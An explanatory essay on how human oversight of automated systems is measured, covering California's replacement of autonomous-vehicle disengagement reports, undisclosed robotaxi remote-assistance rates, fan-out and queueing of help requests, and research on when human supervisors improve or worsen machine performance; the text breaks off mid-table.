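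Another Verge article, copied in techyes.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, argued that the vague definition let companies leave out certain events. According to Consumer Watchdog, the state got eight companies, including Waymo and Cruise, to clarify vague information in their 2017 reports.

California ended disengagement reporting with new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that this reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department accepted the industry's argument that test drivers often switch the system off for routine or discretionary reasons.

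The department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. But the definition that the State Assembly quotes covers only technical failures and takeovers required for safety, so a driver who switched off the system to park had nothing to report. That definition was already meant to count only necessary interventions. In practice, each company decided which interventions were necessary, and companies could decide differently.

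### What California counts now

California replaced the single count of human interventions with several narrower counts. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents them as new safety metrics.

| Report | What companies must report | Which driving it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
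| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |

Companies must also report crashes and miles driven, now in commercial service as well as testing, so crash rates can be calculated for both.

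Immobilisation is the clearest improvement, because a car that is stuck until someone moves it almost certainly needed the help. Companies must also report how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a railway line, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. Without the duration, a two-minute stop would count the same as an hour-long one. San Francisco's emergency crews have waited as long as 90 minutes for a company to send someone, according to a letter from the city's transport agency to the DMV (SFMTA, 2025).

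The immobilisation count still depends on more than the machine's performance. In 2023, activists disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and a car that someone then had to drive away would count. The count also misses some serious stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road when the traffic lights went out, but they eventually finished their trips. A car that sets off again by itself, or after advice from remote staff, doesn't seem to meet the definition, however long it was stopped. The agency had warned in its comments on the draft that a car could wait half an hour for a remote assistant without the company regarding it as unable to continue.

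Hard braking is the only one of the three that involves no human decision, since the car's data show whether it crossed the threshold. That makes it hard to manipulate but also hard to interpret. As SFMTA observed, a sudden stop may be an excellent response to a child running into the road or the result of driving too fast past parked cars. It also noted that, apart from freeways, San Francisco has almost no streets with a limit of 35 mph or more. So the city where companies have done most of their automated driving in California may report hardly any braking events.

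The system failure report directly replaces the disengagement report and has the same main problem. Suppose a car with every sensor working starts to turn the wrong way into a one-way street, and the test driver grabs the wheel. The company could report a failure because the system wasn't driving reliably, or report nothing because nothing had malfunctioned. The agency did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but it found the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one. The department has promised a template that defines each data field, but this will help only if it also makes clear whether cases like the one-way street count as failures.

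### The case for publishing the total anyway

Disengagement totals are a poor way to rank companies, but an outsider can use them to check how a company classifies its takeovers. Suppose a company's test drivers take over 1,000 times in each of two years, over the same distance, and the company classifies 100 takeovers as system failures in the first year and 20 in the second. Because the total didn't change, an outsider who sees both figures will ask whether the cars improved or the company changed its criteria. With only the failure counts, they would conclude that the cars improved by 80%.

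A high intervention rate is also informative. If trained drivers take over every few miles, either the car often fails or the people who know it best often fear that it will. Both possibilities suggest that the company should keep the driver for now. A low rate is much weaker evidence that the driver can be removed, for the reasons given above.

The reports were also nearly the only regular information that outsiders had. A 2019 article in The Verge called them the public's best glimpse of a slow and often opaque process, and SFMTA worried that California was giving up its lead in publishing data for independent researchers. *CA AB3061*, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, would have extended disengagement reports to cars in commercial service, but those cars were still exempt in February 2026.

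The main argument against publishing the disengagement count is the burden on companies, which had to explain every event in writing. Reporting only the total, alongside the miles driven, would avoid most of that work because the car records the total automatically. People would still misuse it to rank companies, and some companies might tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. That danger is serious, but the new failure report creates it too. California probably should have kept publishing the count, though it seems right to have stopped treating it as a measure of safety.

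### The rate that seven companies would not give

Disengagement reports never covered the remote help that driverless taxis get. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent letters to seven companies, including Motional and Nuro, asking 14 questions, including how often remote staff help. The companies answered many of the other questions, but his office reported on 31 March that all seven had refused to disclose the frequency.

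The companies gave commercial reasons. TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage* reports that Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and that Tesla's response left the question out. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes Tesla's letter as saying that such information would reveal "highly sensitive trade secrets". According to *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, from the Swedish trade site etn.se, Waymo did not want American or foreign competitors to learn how mature its technology is.

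If competitors could judge the technology's maturity from how often people help, as Waymo's reason implies, then the public and regulators presumably could too. Yet in 2020 the company's view was that disengagements provided no relevant insights. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a driverless car's request for advice is a different event from a test driver's takeover. Waymo also has information that would help its competitors interpret the rate, such as which streets its cars drive. Even so, it is hard to argue both that a count of human help is uninformative and that publishing it would reveal too much.

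A better argument from the companies would have been that a single figure mixes trivial help with essential help. The tasks of Waymo's remote staff range from checking whether the cabin is clean to deciding whether a car may pass an emergency vehicle. That is a reason to publish a separate figure for each kind of help, but it doesn't justify publishing none.

Legislation might force disclosure. When Markey published his findings, he said he would soon introduce a bill with "robust reporting requirements" for remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)). Other bills address related problems. His AV Safety Data Act, from January 2026, would require companies to report miles, unplanned stops and injuries. A House bill from July would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker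 targets robotaxis* (2026)). California's SB 1246, as analysed in April, includes requirements for remote assistants and data management (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026)). The state's new reports include cars that a remote driver has to move, but not cars that only needed advice.

Any law that requires an assistance rate will have to define it carefully. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests for help in a day. The cars resolve 900 of them before anyone replies, as Waymo says usually happens, and staff answer the other 100. In 40 of those 100 cases, the car would have stayed stuck if nobody had answered. The company could truthfully say that its cars requested help 1,000 times, received it 100 times or needed it 40 times. The first two figures come from the log, but the third requires working out what each car would have done without a reply.

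## How much human attention a system uses

A company can't work out how many staff to employ just from how many of its cars' requests for help were needed. It also has to know how long each request takes, which might be forty seconds or forty minutes, and whether someone has to watch the cars between requests.

### Neglect time and interaction effort

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time (NT) as how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. In their example, a person gives a robot a compass direction, and it drives that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. It makes good progress towards its target straight after an instruction, but the longer the person ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped at an obstacle, so its average progress falls.

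Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person spends on a robot each time they return to it. They spend most of that time thinking. They have to pick a robot to help, find out what is going on around it, decide what it should do and turn the decision into commands. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that finding out what is going on around each robot is the main limit on how many robots one person can run, however capable the robots are.

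From these two times they calculate the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and the number of robots that one person can run:

attention demand = IE/(IE + NT)

fan-out = 1/attention demand = (IE + NT)/IE

Suppose a robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. Its attention demand is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, and the fan-out is 10. While the operator helps one robot for a minute, the other nine run by themselves.

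A higher neglect time isn't always an improvement. If engineers halve the speed of the robot in the example, it takes twice as long to reach the next tree, so neglect time rises to 18 minutes and fan-out to 19. The person can now run nearly twice as many robots, but together they do about as much work as the original ten. A change that raises neglect time can also raise interaction effort. A robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might run alone for an hour, but if writing the instructions takes 20 minutes, its fan-out is only 4.

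The formula also assumes that the person knows when to come back. In the warehouse, 59 half-minute interventions a shift would give an attention demand of 6% and a fan-out of 16. But the picking robot doesn't report its failures, so if the woman left to help 15 other robots, most of the bad boxes would leave before she got back. Its fan-out is 1 until the robot can call her or somebody checks the boxes later.

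Interaction effort is hard to observe directly because nobody can see whether a person is thinking about the robot. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and treating any improvement in it as a sign that the robot demands less attention. Alternatively, experimenters can give someone more robots than they can handle and count the average number working at once. This average estimates the fan-out, which can be combined with the neglect time (NT) to calculate interaction effort as IE = NT/(fan-out − 1).

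### An experiment with forty people

In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich used the second-task method to measure how well robots tolerate neglect. Forty people guided simulated robots to targets in 20 mazes, over 120 ten-minute sessions. Each person looked after two robots in turn and did two-digit sums when neither was due for attention. A computer varied how long each robot went without help, so the experimenters could see what happened after short and long neglect.

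A robot's performance score at each moment was the speed at which it approached its target divided by the fastest speed possible. A robot on the best route at full speed scored 1, a stationary one scored 0, and one heading directly away could score −1. The complexity of the surroundings was also estimated, from the number of junctions and the amount of clutter. One of the mazes averaged 0.37 on this scale, and a simpler one averaged 0.22.

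The experiment compared three ways of controlling the robots. With a joystick, performance rose within seconds of a person taking over and fell to zero as soon as they let go. A robot that accepted one instruction at a time, such as "turn right at the next intersection", kept going for a while without attention. A robot that followed a series of markers dropped on a map tolerated neglect best, although people took about ten seconds longer to get it performing well than they did with the joystick.

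With all three methods, performance fell as the surroundings became more complex, because a robot needs a decision sooner when there are more junctions and obstacles. Performance fell fastest for the robot that took one instruction at a time. In fairly simple mazes, that robot outperformed the one that followed markers but took more of the person's time, so the better choice depended on what else the person had to do.

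A neglect time applies only to the operating conditions and the standard of acceptable performance used to measure it. Crandall and Goodrich set the standard at half of peak performance. A stricter standard would have shortened every neglect time, even with the same robots. They acknowledge that their measured values don't carry over to real robots, because the robots and mazes were simulated.

### When two robots ask at once

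Fan-out is an average, and it describes how many robots one person can handle only if the robots need help one at a time. If ten robots each need one minute of help in every ten, a perfect timetable would keep the person constantly busy without making any robot wait. But real robots get stuck at irregular times, so sometimes two need help at once and one has to wait, and at other times none needs help and the person is idle.

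If the periods of neglect and help vary randomly around averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute (with exponential distributions, the usual simple assumption), queueing theory gives an average wait of about two minutes before each of the ten robots gets help. Each robot then runs by itself for 75% of the time instead of the planned 90%, even though the person is idle for 17% of the shift.

Larger teams share the load better, but they still need spare staff. Take 100 robots that each ask for help once an hour and need two minutes of it. Together they create 200 minutes of work an hour, enough for 3.33 people, so at least four are necessary. If requests arrive independently and the time to answer one varies randomly, a formula by the Danish telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang gives the share that have to wait. With *a* = 3.33 and four staff, it is

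share that wait = *B*/(*A* + *B*)

where *A* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6 = 16.1 and *B* = (*a*⁴/24) × 4/(4 − *a*) = 30.9. The result is 66%. Four people can answer 120 requests an hour and 100 arrive, so the average wait is 0.66/(120 − 100) of an hour, or two minutes. The same method gives the figures for five and six staff.

| Staff | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Average wait, those that wait |
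|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 24 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 7 seconds | 45 seconds |

If four people supervised 100 of these robots, two requests in three would have to wait, even though the simple fan-out of 30 implies that four people could run 120. Hiring two more people would cut the average wait by about 95%, but the staff would then be idle for almost half their time. Whether the extra staff are worth hiring depends on what a robot does while it waits. A warehouse robot that waits two minutes loses a few picks, whereas a car may be blocking a junction.

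How the company assigns requests matters almost as much as how many people it hires. If each of the four looked after their own 25 robots instead of sharing requests, one person could be idle while a colleague had five robots waiting, and the average wait would be ten minutes instead of two. Waymo's agents share requests. According to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), an agent who has answered one car returns to a general pool and takes the next request from any car. But Waymo sends each request only to agents with the right certification, which partly splits the pool.

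An experiment with people complicates the claim that fan-out overstates capacity. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people run teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots fetched objects from a maze, and for each object the person had to find a city on a map, as a stand-in for identifying something in a video. The score was the number of objects collected in eight minutes, minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

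| Robots in the team | Average interaction | Average neglect time | Average wait for help | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 seconds | 22 seconds | 9 seconds | 18% |
| 4 | 17 seconds | 37 seconds | 27 seconds | 33% |
| 6 | 16 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 43% |
| 8 | 16 seconds | 52 seconds | 68 seconds | 50% |

In teams of eight, each robot spent half its time waiting, so on average only about four were doing useful work or getting help. People collected no more objects with eight robots than with six, and they lost more robots with six or eight than with smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings put the true fan-out between four and six.

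The simple formula gave a little over 2 with times from the two-robot teams and 4.3 with times from the eight-robot teams. It mostly understated how many robots a person could usefully run. One reason is that measured neglect time depends on how busy the person is. People with two robots often gave a robot new instructions before it needed them, which shortened the measured neglect time, while people with eight left each robot alone until it stopped.

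The other reason is that waiting did little harm in this task. A robot could stand in the maze safely as long as it got out before time ran out, so adding a fifth robot could improve results even when all of them waited a good deal. A modified formula that counted waiting as part of each interaction gave steadier estimates, but they were even lower. The experiment is compatible with the queue calculation of how long robots wait, since it shows that people can sometimes tolerate those waits. The acceptable wait is presumably much shorter for driverless cars in traffic.

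### How many cars one remote assistant covers

Robotaxi companies publish the number of cars per remote assistant, which looks like a fan-out. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. WeRide (2026), a Chinese competitor, reported in its annual results that its ratio in China had risen from 10 in 2024 to 40. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, gives a figure of 20 for Pony.ai, which has described it as the number of cars one assistant can effectively monitor.

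These are staffing ratios, not measured fan-outs. A staffing ratio only shows how many people the company put on duty for its cars. To measure fan-out, a company would have to increase the number of cars per assistant until waits grew or the service got worse, and then report the ratio at which that happened. Waymo could double its staffing ratio by sending half of its agents home, without improving the cars. Its agents may also spend much of the shift waiting for requests, in which case they could cover far more than 43 cars each.

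The ratio of assistants to cars can depend on much besides the software. Elektroniktidningen, relying on an industry newsletter that followed WeRide's earnings call, gives the company's own figures as one assistant for every three cars in Saudi Arabia and one for every 40 in China. The software could be identical in both places, but a young service in a new country probably has cautious managers, a small fleet and perhaps stricter local rules.

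The fourfold improvement in China is also ambiguous. WeRide credits an upgraded remote assistance system, which could shorten each interaction, and a simulation platform that now resolves rare situations better, which could make interactions less frequent. Halving the interaction time while doubling the neglect time would raise fan-out almost fourfold. But employing fewer operators per car would produce the same ratio even if the cars needed just as much attention. WeRide presents the figure as a cut in labour costs and doesn't report how often its cars request help or how long they wait for it.

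The companies also count different things. Waymo's 3,000 cars include those that are parked, charging or under repair. Its fleet drives about four million miles a week, or an average of 24,000 miles every hour. If a working car averages 15 mph, about 1,600 cars are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent instead of 43. The 70 agents also include a team that deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks, so fewer than 70 answer ordinary questions.

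The number of people on duty is also smaller than the number employed. Keeping 70 positions filled around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. Counting everyone employed, Waymo has about one remote assistant for every ten cars.

Waymo wouldn't tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often its cars receive help, but the published figures set a limit on how much they can get. Seventy people can supply at most 70 hours of help an hour, and Waymo's cars completed over 400,000 paid rides a week. Even if the agents were never idle, each ride would get at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. A human taxi driver spends the whole ride driving, so Waymo has removed most of the driving labour. The limit doesn't show how many rides would have failed without help.

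### The San Francisco blackout

The queue calculation assumed that robots ask for help independently of each other. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars met the same problem that evening.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, which is the normal rule for human drivers. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that evening, but some first sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. A sharp spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service until the following day.

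Suppose the same kind of event, a power cut, makes 50 of the 100 robots ask for help at once, while ordinary requests keep coming at 100 an hour. The six staff can answer 180 requests an hour, which leaves room for 80 extra, so they need almost 40 minutes to clear the backlog. If the power stays out and every robot asks again every five minutes, the work rises from 200 to 2,400 minutes an hour, which would take at least 40 people instead of six.

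A company is unlikely to keep 40 people on duty for a power cut that might come once in several years. It can instead train other employees to help in an emergency, or take cars off the road before the queue of requests grows. It can also remove the cars' need to ask. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Each request takes only seconds to answer, so the requests may have seemed to need little staff time until hundreds of cars could send them at once.

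A company can have a quiet average week and still have too few staff for an emergency. The average wait for help could be a few seconds over a year but half an hour on the one evening when emergency vehicles most need clear streets. To show it was prepared, a company would have to publish its longest waits or test its staff against a simulated blackout.

### Return on human effort

Attention demand measures how much attention people give a system, but not what the system achieves with it. Researchers who train fleets of robots therefore also use "return on human effort", which Hoque and colleagues proposed in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022). It divides the fleet's total reward, such as the number of boxes packed, by the amount of human help the fleet receives. In their simulations, 100 robots shared a much smaller number of supervisors, and a program decided which robots got help. The best allocation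 method achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the methods it was compared with. The supervisors were also programs, which, unlike people, don't get tired or need time to work out where a robot is.

A ratio like this can favour a fleet that does little. If one fleet packs 100 boxes with one minute of help and another packs 900 with ten minutes, the first has the higher ratio, at 100 boxes per minute of help against 90. Most warehouses would still want the second, because the extra nine minutes bring 800 more boxes.

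Whether Amazon's stowing robots save human work depends on how long each fault takes to fix. The robots were slightly slower than people, at 224 items an hour against 243, but one person fed three stations, which makes 672 items per hour of that person's work. At the success rates Amazon reported, the three stations would also have about 38 faults an hour that a person should fix. If each fault takes a minute to fix, the robots stow about 410 items per hour of human work, 70% more than people do by hand. If each takes three minutes, they stow about 230, and the staff would stow more by hand.

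Tracking human help is more important for robots that learn from practice, since people often help them during training and then step back. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a training method called HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects a robot arm while it learns by trial and error. They reported success, speed and human corrections together. After one to 2.5 hours of practice on most tasks, which included inserting computer parts, the robots succeeded nearly every time, and people had almost stopped correcting them. The robots succeeded about twice as often as robots that had only imitated people, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

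Here, human help fell as the robots' performance improved. The evidence is stronger than a falling intervention count alone, because the researchers also tested the finished robots without corrections. The results cover only tasks the robots had practised, in the place where they had practised them. A new task would need a new round of teaching.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, applied a related approach to a much more general model in 2025. The model, π*0.6, learned from demonstrations, from its own attempts and from corrections by people who took over when it went wrong. The company measured throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour, which falls when a robot works slowly or fails often. On some of the hardest tasks, the extra training more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

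Running for thirteen hours is impressive for a learned coffee-making robot, but running time alone doesn't measure how much human attention it needs. If a person refills the beans and takes away the cups every ten minutes, the robot still depends on human work, even if it never makes a mistake. Someone comparing it with a barista would want the number of good drinks per hour of human work, including the time spent refilling and clearing.

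### Labour outside the formulas

Neglect time and interaction effort cover the work of instructing a robot while it runs, but not the work needed to get it running. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that in their own field, a robot might need little attention in use because engineers had spent months reprogramming it. They regarded that work as interaction too, and thought it could take far more time than the robot's periods of independent work.

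Setting up a robot can take more labour than the robot saves. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours preparing a robot for a new product, and the robot then saves half an hour of human work for every hour it runs. It has to run for 80 hours to make up for the setup. If the warehouse changes the packaging after 60 hours, the robot will have used more labour than it replaced. Someone may also have to put the objects back after every attempt during training and testing. At 20 seconds per attempt, 100 attempts require 33 minutes of resetting, which a log of corrections doesn't include.

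Remote assistants are a relatively small part of the workforce described in Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, which also includes mechanics, electricians for the chargers, depot staff who prepare the cars for passengers, security guards, and professional drivers who test the technology. Tesla's letter mentions field representatives, who recover a car by hand when neither the software nor the remote staff can move it. A taxi company also needs mechanics and cleaners, so a comparison with human drivers should include only the difference. But chargers, sensors and test drivers add work that an ordinary taxi fleet wouldn't have, and a ratio of 43 cars per assistant excludes this work.

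Some remote assistance can also help train the system. Motional, another driverless car developer, told the senator that routes its remote staff had reviewed could become training data and reduce the need for assistance later. A minute spent on such a route helps one car now and may help the whole fleet next year. Counting the full minute in this week's attention demand would overstate the attention needed to run the cars, while leaving out the people who label the other training data would understate it. A company could reasonably divide the time either way, provided that it used the same method every year.

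## Whether a human supervisor makes the result better

Human supervisors prevent some failures and cause others, so a company that pays somebody to watch a machine may not get fewer failures overall. Which effect is larger depends on the same three shares that described the picking robot and its supervisor.

### Failures prevented and failures caused

A supervised task can fail in two ways. The machine can fail without the supervisor catching it, which happens in a share *p*(1 − *d*) of tasks. Or the machine would have succeeded and the supervisor spoils the run, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Together these give

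failure rate of the supervised system = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

For the warehouse this is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029, which matches the 29 wrong boxes in 1,000. The machine alone would fail at the rate *p*, so supervision helps if the supervised rate is lower than *p*. That is true when

*p*·*d* > (1 − *p*)·*f*

The left side is the share of tasks in which the supervisor prevents a failure, and the right side is the share in which she causes one. Here are two machines, each over 10,000 tasks:

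| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *d*, *f* | 2%, 70%, 1% | 0.5%, 50%, 1% |
| Failures of the machine alone | 200 | 50 |
| Failures the supervisor prevents | 140 | 25 |
| Failures the supervisor causes | 98 | about 100 |
| Failures of the supervised system | 158 (1.58%) | about 125 (1.25%) |

Supervision reduces the first machine's failures by about a fifth but multiplies the second machine's by two and a half. The second supervisor is less watchful, but even if she caught all 50 of her machine's failures, she would still cause about 100 by spoiling 1% of the good runs. Such a low error rate does more harm than good here because the machine has so few failures to catch.

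Rearranging the condition shows that a supervisor stops being useful when *p* falls below *f*/(*d* + *f*). For the second supervisor that threshold is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, so she makes the results worse if the machine fails less often than that.

### Unequal harm

The formula counts every failure equally, and this is its most serious omission. Braking needlessly for a plastic bag costs a few seconds, whereas braking for a pedestrian may save a life. If a prevented failure would have cost *H* and a spoiled run costs *h*, supervision reduces the total harm when

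*p*·*d*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*h*

The second supervisor causes about four times as many failures as she prevents, so she is still worth having if the failures she prevents are more than four times as bad as the ones she causes. On the road, the failures a test driver prevents may be thousands of times as bad as the ones the driver causes, so a company can sensibly keep a test driver whose interventions are mostly unnecessary.

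However, the average *d* may not apply to the worst failures. Suppose 45 of the second machine's 50 failures are dropped items and five are wrong medicines in a sealed box. A supervisor who catches 25 dropped items and no wrong medicines has a *d* of 50%, but she stops none of the harm she was hired to prevent.

The formula also includes only one benefit of supervision, correcting errors. A supervisor may notice an opportunity the machine would have missed, such as an unexplored room, which can improve the result even if nothing was going wrong. But people may give a supervised machine harder work because someone is watching it, which raises *p*.

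### Why supervisors can get worse as machines get better

The two machines in the table could be the same machine a year apart. Its failure rate without supervision has fallen by three quarters, from 2% to 0.5%. But its failure rate with supervision has fallen by only about a fifth, partly because the supervisor now catches half the machine's failures instead of 70%.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this might happen in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at watching a display that rarely changes, and Bainbridge cited research showing that attention fades within about half an hour. Taking over requires practice, which people no longer get when the machine does the routine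 work. They may also have to take over in unusual conditions, when the job is hardest. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

Researchers call this loss of attention "complacency". Someone who has watched 10,000 good picks has good reason to expect another, so complacency isn't necessarily laziness. But a supervisor who looks less often will catch fewer of the remaining failures, which may also be harder to notice because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

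Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the automation functioned, but they performed worse when it failed and knew less about what was going on. These losses were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. That suggests a program that highlights a suspicious shadow on a scan is safer to supervise than one that gives a diagnosis, although the experiments are older than today's AI systems.

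More recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, doctors who supervise the tool have become less able to notice what it misses.

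In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. They cite research in which experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They want developers to build in moments that make people stop and think, and employers to rotate supervisors and give them practice at the underlying task. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays, so it doesn't establish how far *d* falls in any particular job. The proposed remedies are sensible, but they take up staff time that the agents were meant to save.

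Few companies know their supervisors' *d*. Donmez, Pina and Cummings point out in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* that critical errors are so rare in most fields that some operators never see one in their careers. A realistic experiment therefore contains too few errors to measure how well people monitor. Estimating a *d* of around 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 failures, and a machine that fails 0.5% of the time needs about 19,200 tasks to produce them. The warehouse could plant wrong items to get an answer sooner, but people who see more failures probably watch more closely, so the test would overstate the share they normally catch.

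### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI did, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. The birds are an example of the first case and the hotel reviews of the second. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right. In the formula, these weaker performers have a low *d* and a high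 *f*.

The result also depended on the kind of task. The combination performed worse on tasks where people had to choose between given options. It performed better on average on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, but these made up only about a tenth of the results, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These findings give us reason not to assume that putting a person in charge improves a good machine, but they don't show that supervisors are generally useless. In nearly all of the experiments, a person received the AI's suggestion and made the final decision in every case. The supervisor of a picking robot acts only when something looks wrong, so she has fewer chances to spoil good work but more time to lose concentration. The experiments also mostly measured accuracy, which gives trivial and disastrous mistakes the same weight.

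### Robot search teams with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which teams of three or four physical ground robots searched an outdoor course in Australia for 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy representing a survivor. Two expert operators took turns over 12 missions of 30 minutes each. In six missions the operator could redirect or steer the robots, and in the other six the robots chose their own routes.

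| | Operator could steer | Robots chose their own routes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |
| Average time from a robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to a scored report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The operators seem to have helped, mainly by sending robots to promising areas and getting them through difficult spots. In one pair of missions, an added obstacle left a narrow gap that held up the robots without an operator, while an operator got the other team past it. But in two of the six pairs, both teams found the same number of objects. A difference of nine objects could easily depend on one or two such gaps, and there were too few emergency stops to compare.

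Steering took time away from the operators' other job, checking the robots' detections and reporting the real ones, and they were slower at both steps when they could also steer. The "autonomous" missions still needed a person too, because the robots' detectors raised so many false alarms that someone had to confirm every find. The experiment therefore measured only the value of letting a person steer, not the overall value of having a person involved.

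The interviews show how supervisors can do harm. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the team lost confidence in the robots and took control, and the robots then rolled over and were damaged. Another said he had wanted to intervene more on one mission, perhaps because the course was harder or because trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood. The share of good runs that a supervisor interrupts can therefore change from day to day, even with the same machine. After watching the robots work without them, the operators said they would interfere less.

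### When an intervention makes the robot do worse

Both of those operators had about 100 missions of experience. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and five experienced operators. Each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for it to go to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers then continued the simulation from that moment and compared the ground the robot covered with what it would have covered alone.

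Unlike a count of interventions, this comparison shows whether each intervention helped. On average, the robot covered more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone. It did not do detectably better with help from novices, and some novices' interventions reduced the area covered. Novices stepped in earlier, often when the robot would have recovered by itself, and some pointed it back into the narrow passage where it had been stuck.

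In the third tunnel, the robot alone did better than the robot with human help. It made good progress until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants noticed that mistake, and many had already used their one intervention on something else. People who could intervene repeatedly might have done better, or might have interrupted the robot more.

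Novices were the most likely to do harm, but they didn't know it. They rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8, while the intermediate group gave 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered. The exact differences between groups are uncertain because there were only five experienced operators, and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four attempts as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, a company that gives a new employee control over a capable robot should probably teach them when to leave it alone.

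### Breast screening with fewer readings

The best evidence that a person and a machine can do better together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a process in which an AI system first scored each scan for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas to help them.

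Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the reading workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* after following the women for two years. Those results include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some develop after the screening, but others were already present when the radiologists read the scan.

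| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
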